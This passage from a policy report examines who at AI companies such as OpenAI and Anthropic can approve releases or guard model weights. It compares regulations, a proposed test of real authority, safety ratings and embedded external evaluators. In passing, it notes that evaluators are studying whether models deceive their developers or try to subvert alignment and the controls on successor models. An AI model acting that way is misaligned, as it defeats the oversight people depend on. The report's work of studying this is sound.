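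On paper, the accord requires more of boards than California's SB 53, which doesn't mandate a committee. But a company that dissolved its committee next year would break its commitment but not the law. OpenAI might also say that its parent foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already fills this role, in which case signing would change little.

A company could make the accord enforceable by writing the auditor and the committee into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise the company for not following through. Whether a signatory does this would be a good sign of how seriously it takes the accord.

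The table compares the accord with the Californian and European rules.

| Instrument | Does it bind the company? | Duties for the board | Duties for a named individual | Theft, release or both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Directors must receive staff reports | None | Both, though a theft is reportable only if someone is hurt |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | None specified | None | Both |
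| EU Code of Practice | Only companies that sign, as a way to show compliance with the Act | Oversight, through a committee or an independent body | Duties for executive roles; the company picks the people | Both |
| White House accord | No | A committee, on a voluntary basis | None reported | Internal controls in general |

### Can OpenAI's Irish board oversee the weights?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides responsibility for these rules between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. The framework also makes the Irish company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes".

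This gives regulators a company inside the EU to question. But the framework doesn't identify which company holds the weights or employs the people who guard them. The Irish company may have no copies, or only those on European servers.

A board can oversee model weights without having access to them. The Code defines oversight as supervising the company's processes, and a bank's directors can do that for a vault even if none of them has a key. But they need to know what happens at the vault, and the people who run it have to respond when the directors object.

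OpenAI's published documents give the Irish board little power to check or control security at the American company. OpenAI will present material changes to the framework to the board "for oversight", as it will to the SSC. OpenAI doesn't mention any right for the board to see the American company's security logs, commission an inspection there, refuse a copy or order a change. Under Appendix B, the CEO or a delegate still decides on deployment.

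The Irish board has more power over release than over theft. Because the Irish company is the provider in the EU, its directors could presumably refuse to offer a model there. That refusal would have some effect if the model were hosted, but if OpenAI published the weights in the United States, Europeans could download them anyway. If a thief copied the weights from a server in Texas, keeping the model off the European market would not protect anyone.

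If the American security team discovers such a theft on a Monday, the Code requires a report by Saturday, but the Irish company can't send one until its American colleagues tell it what happened. If they wait until Thursday to be sure, the directors have two days left. The directors could argue that the five days start only when the Irish company finds out, but the AI Office might well reply that a group can't extend the deadline by withholding information from its subsidiary.

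Based on the documents, the Irish board can be legally responsible for oversight and may be able to keep a model out of the EU. There is no public evidence that it can make anyone protect the weights better.

OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of the framework it maintains for the Code, so the full version may say who holds the other three responsibilities. The two companies may also have an agreement that gives the Irish directors what they need. A useful agreement would guarantee them regular security reports, notice of any suspected theft within a day, and the right to send in an independent inspector. OpenAI could disclose that such an agreement exists without revealing anything about its defences.

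### Fines for the company and consequences for people

The penalties in California and the EU fall on the company, even if an executive knowingly leaves the weights poorly protected. Shareholders bear the cost of the fine, and the company decides whether the executive loses a bonus or a job. Under other laws, prosecutors can charge an employee who steals weights, and shareholders can sometimes sue directors who ignored clear warnings.

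The case for adding personal liability is that a $1 million fine is too small to change how a rich company behaves, but even a modest personal fine might make an executive read the document before signing it. Personal liability would also force the company to decide who that executive is, because a regulator can hold only specific people personally liable.

But the wrong person might be held liable. A company could name its CISO while the chief executive keeps the power without being liable. Good candidates would then avoid the CISO job. People who fear a personal fine may also hide a theft, even though early reporting matters more than punishment. Personal liability would be fair only for someone with the authority and budget to prevent the failure, which at most companies means the chief executive or someone very close to that level.

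Regulators can make progress without settling this argument. The Commission can already require a provider to supply any information needed to show compliance with Article 55. It could ask each provider, in confidence, who is responsible for the weights, what that person can refuse, and who has overruled them in the past year.

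## How can an outsider tell whether a named owner has real authority?

An outsider can often find out who holds a title at an AI company, but not whether that person has ever refused anything. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how often staff challenge a release, how often someone refuses a request for the weights, or how often an executive overrules that refusal. The European Commission can demand those figures, but customers, investors and journalists can't, so they have to rely on published documents and on people with first-hand knowledge of how the company works.

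### A person, a date, a number and a stop

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a test that anyone can apply to a company's public statements. A company that claims somebody can say no has to supply four things:

- The name of the person who decides. A committee or a job title isn't enough, because outsiders need someone they can question afterwards.
- The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will take effect.
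- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge or how long the checks took.
- A stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer. A company that has done neither can pass this part by admitting it.

A statement that lacks any one of the four does not answer the question. The number and the stop matter most, because a communications department could quickly supply a name and a date.

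Frequent stops might mean that the approver is vigilant, or that the teams below keep sending up bad proposals. Rosenbacke and colleagues learn more from the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. Suppose staff challenge 12 of a company's 40 release decisions in a year, and the company changes five as a result without stopping any outright. Objections there evidently affect decisions. If staff challenged none of the 40, either every decision was sound or nobody thought it worth objecting.

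A company whose approver has never refused a release can still rehearse a refusal. The approver would refuse to release a model that is ready to launch, without warning the product team, and an outside observer would watch whether the engineers withheld it and whether anyone senior reversed the refusal. A rehearsed refusal is easier to obey than a real one because no revenue is at stake, but it would still expose an approver whom the engineers ignore.

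The test is new, and nobody has shown that companies passing it make safer decisions. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

### What a decision record contains

Most of the numbers would come from decision records, which Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write before they act. A record covers five stages: the evidence and its source, any objections raised in advance, the name of the person who decided, whether there was still time to halt or reverse the decision, and the eventual result.

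Suppose a company wants to place a copy of its newest model with a second cloud host. A security engineer inspects the host and reports that its staff would hold the encryption keys. The CISO objects in writing. The head of infrastructure approves the transfer anyway on 3 February and gives a reason. According to the record, anyone on a short list can cancel until noon on 5 February, when the transfer starts, and nobody can reliably undo it after that. A month later someone adds to the record that the host has handed over the keys and that they found no sign of other copies in the logs.

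An independent supervisor would read all of this. The public would get a summary confirming that the record exists and stating who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep challengers' names private so that junior staff could object safely, but the summary would name anyone who overrode a warning.

The records also have to cover decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents to class as minor, because those decisions may have made the launch almost inevitable by the time a chief executive approves it. If a company adds objections to the records after a decision, it can show that it heard them but not that they could have changed the outcome.

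### OpenAI and Anthropic against the test

The table applies the test to what the two companies have made public. "Undisclosed" means the company hasn't published the item, though it may well exist.

| Decision | Person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | The CEO, Sam Altman, or an undisclosed delegate | April 2025 | Undisclosed | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026; who decided is undisclosed |
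| OpenAI, protection of weights | Undisclosed | May 2026 for the published controls | Undisclosed | Paused Astra work that didn't meet its security requirements in August 2026; who decided is undisclosed |
| Anthropic, release | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the Risk Reports | July 2026 for the latest policy | Undisclosed | Limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026; who decided is undisclosed |
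| Anthropic, protection of weights | The same two for the overall standard; undisclosed for individual requests | May 2025 for the access controls | An expected 5 to 10 per cent of staff on security work; refusals undisclosed | Undisclosed |

By a strict standard, none of the four rows contains an answer, because neither company publishes a number about its decisions. Anthropic's staffing figure is measurable, but it measures effort, not whether anyone can refuse. Still, Anthropic identifies two executives who judge whether its security is good enough, while OpenAI's public documents name no one in the equivalent role for its weights.

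Both companies have stopped or restricted something, which counts in their favour. But a chief executive's decision to hold back his own model shows only that he can change his own plans. It would be better evidence if the Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had refused a release that the chief executive wanted.

A gap in a company's public documents does not always mean that the company has nothing in place. Someone who had read only OpenAI's own documents on gpt-oss might have concluded that OpenAI had no internal thresholds for biology, though it told METR that it did. A company can easily remove this doubt by stating that it has a named owner for the weights, even if it gives the name only to a regulator.

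### What other evidence can add

Outsiders have at least five other sources to draw on, and none of them can directly stop a release or a copy.

| Source | What it can reveal about authority | Who pays | What it can do if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security certification | Whether assets and risks have owners on paper | The company | Withhold the certificate |
| Outside audit or review | Whether staff followed the published process | Usually the company | Report a failure |
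| Independent rating | What the company has published or chosen to answer | The rating organisation | Give a low grade |
| Embedded evaluators | Systems, documents and conversations within an agreed scope | The company or the evaluator | Publish, subject to the contract |
| Staff reports | Overruled warnings and informal pressure | Nobody pays for the report, and the employee may lose a salary | Alert directors, regulators or the press |

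If a company's ISO 27001 certificate covers the machines that hold the weights, it is evidence that the company has listed an owner for them. But an auditor might see the CISO listed as the owner of "model weights" in the inventory without learning that the head of research overrules the CISO every month.

An outside review of a safety framework can examine more closely how a decision was made. METR has carried out several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year. A reviewer could compare the dates of the evidence, the objection and the approval to see whether the approval came first. The usual weakness of such reviews is the reviewer's financial dependence on the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions before both firms collapsed. They judge a reviewer's independence by who can dismiss the reviewer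 and who pays. Anthropic has made some progress on the first part by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust reject the reviewers the company picks.

### How the ratings work

The best-known comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies and sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded each company from A to F in each area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

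| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic's B for governance covers four indicators, one on the company's structure and mandate and three on whistleblowing, so it is not a grade for who controls releases. That question comes up more directly under "risk governance", one of four indicators for safety frameworks, but the experts graded whole areas, so risk governance has no grade of its own.

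The written recommendations help more here than the letters. The panel advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It told Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, because the panel couldn't tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

None of the index's 37 indicator titles mentions the security of weights, though an expert could consider it when grading how a company treats its risks. An older set of scores, reproduced on the online reference page *Lab Behavior & Industry*, rates how well 16 companies kept the voluntary safety commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. The companies averaged 17 per cent on securing model weights, compared with 71 per cent on sharing safety research. Eleven scored zero on securing weights, and Anthropic scored highest, at 75 per cent. These figures are second-hand,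 so they are weak evidence. If the raters relied on public evidence, a zero could also mean that a company kept its defences secret.

Ratings favour companies that answer questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the Future of Life Institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they received four of the five lowest grades. Mistral told reporters that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing open models, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is a fair complaint about some indicators, but an open-weight developer still has to decide who approves publication. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Astra pauses or Anthropic's July policy.

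### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with something close to an employee's access, could see more of how a decision is made than any other outsider. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, which someone who tests only the finished version can't examine. An embedded evaluator could trace a safety objection up through management and find out who overruled it.

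Anthropic has begun to give a METR team such access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks are fairly narrow:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
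- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

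These subjects are worthwhile, but they concern how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. None of the four has announced a study of who can copy the weights or whether OpenAI follows the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The evaluators might learn about either by chance, but a team that stays six weeks may never see a disputed release.

OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo's researchers see. It chooses which employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, and it may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but agrees with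 other critics that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Apollo did secure the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which could be one of the most useful terms for an outsider. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had refused its request to interview the person who approves internal deployments, readers would learn something about authority.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it doesn't ask to approve the full text, only to remove confidential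 information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Requiring approval is a more serious restriction than redaction, because readers can at least see that a redaction exists.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab with which they do other significant business. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice however good its staff are.

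Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor. Laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own evaluators directly, and the supervisor could halt a few listed actions, such as the release of a model above a stated capability level. The proposal is based on banking, where supervisors can ask questions, then issue warnings, then give orders. The researchers admit that such powers can go unused. The Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest measures.

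In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. AFP describes the order as a block on releasing Mythos to foreigners that lasted from 12 to 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. These cases are good evidence of the government's power, but they don't show whether anyone inside either company could have stopped or limited the release.

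### What staff can report

Employees are the most likely to know that an executive overruled a refusal in a private conversation or message. The warnings about OpenAI's security became public because people familiar with them spoke to Reuters; no certificate or rating had revealed them. A single account may be mistaken or come from someone with a grievance, so it is much stronger evidence when a document or a second employee supports it.

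Companies can also eliminate this source. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs may give embedded evaluators only the official version.

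This is a reason to compare sources instead of choosing the best one. Suppose a company names its CISO as the owner of the weights, its certificate covers the right systems, and an evaluator confirms that the CISO refused three requests to copy them last year. If two employees then say that the head of research got all three copies anyway, the outsider should trust the paperwork less and ask the company for its records of the three decisions.

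### Scapegoats, committees and secrets

A chief executive might welcome a named owner as someone to blame. If the CISO is the named owner and someone steals the weights, the company can dismiss the CISO and change nothing else. Even when a company names an owner in good faith, the arrangement can make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this caution to that of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

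They reply that a review should judge the decision, not the outcome, by checking the record to see whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. This protects the CISO who asked for money to secure the second cloud host and didn't get it. The record would list the CISO as the challenger and the executive who refused the money as the decision-maker. But this protection works only if the company records the budget decision as well as the transfer, and many companies would not think of the budget as a decision about weights.

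A committee is harder to bribe or bully than one person and brings more knowledge to the decision, but each member can later say that the others were content. Under Sweden's 1809 constitution, the king's decisions were void unless a minister also signed them, and the minister answered for them. An AI company could similarly let a committee decide, record each vote, and require one member to sign and answer for the decision. If the committee never records a dissent, outsiders should be suspicious, because people who examine difficult releases carefully will sometimes disagree.

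Secrecy is the hardest problem in protecting weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a public chart of who holds which power shows an attacker where to apply pressure, and that a decision record may describe a weakness. They propose publishing the existence of each record and its outcome while the supervisor keeps the evidence. Anything kept secret would need a stated reason and an end date. No AI company has such a supervisor yet, so for now the full record would have to go to an embedded evaluator or a regulator.

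Publishing even a single statistic can help a thief. If a company reported that it refused no access requests in a year, attackers would learn that its approvers say yes to everyone. The company could reduce this risk by publishing the figure a year late, after fixing the problem and having an outsider confirm the fix. The names of junior approvers, the location of each copy of the weights and the list of current exceptions should stay private for as long as they would help an attacker.
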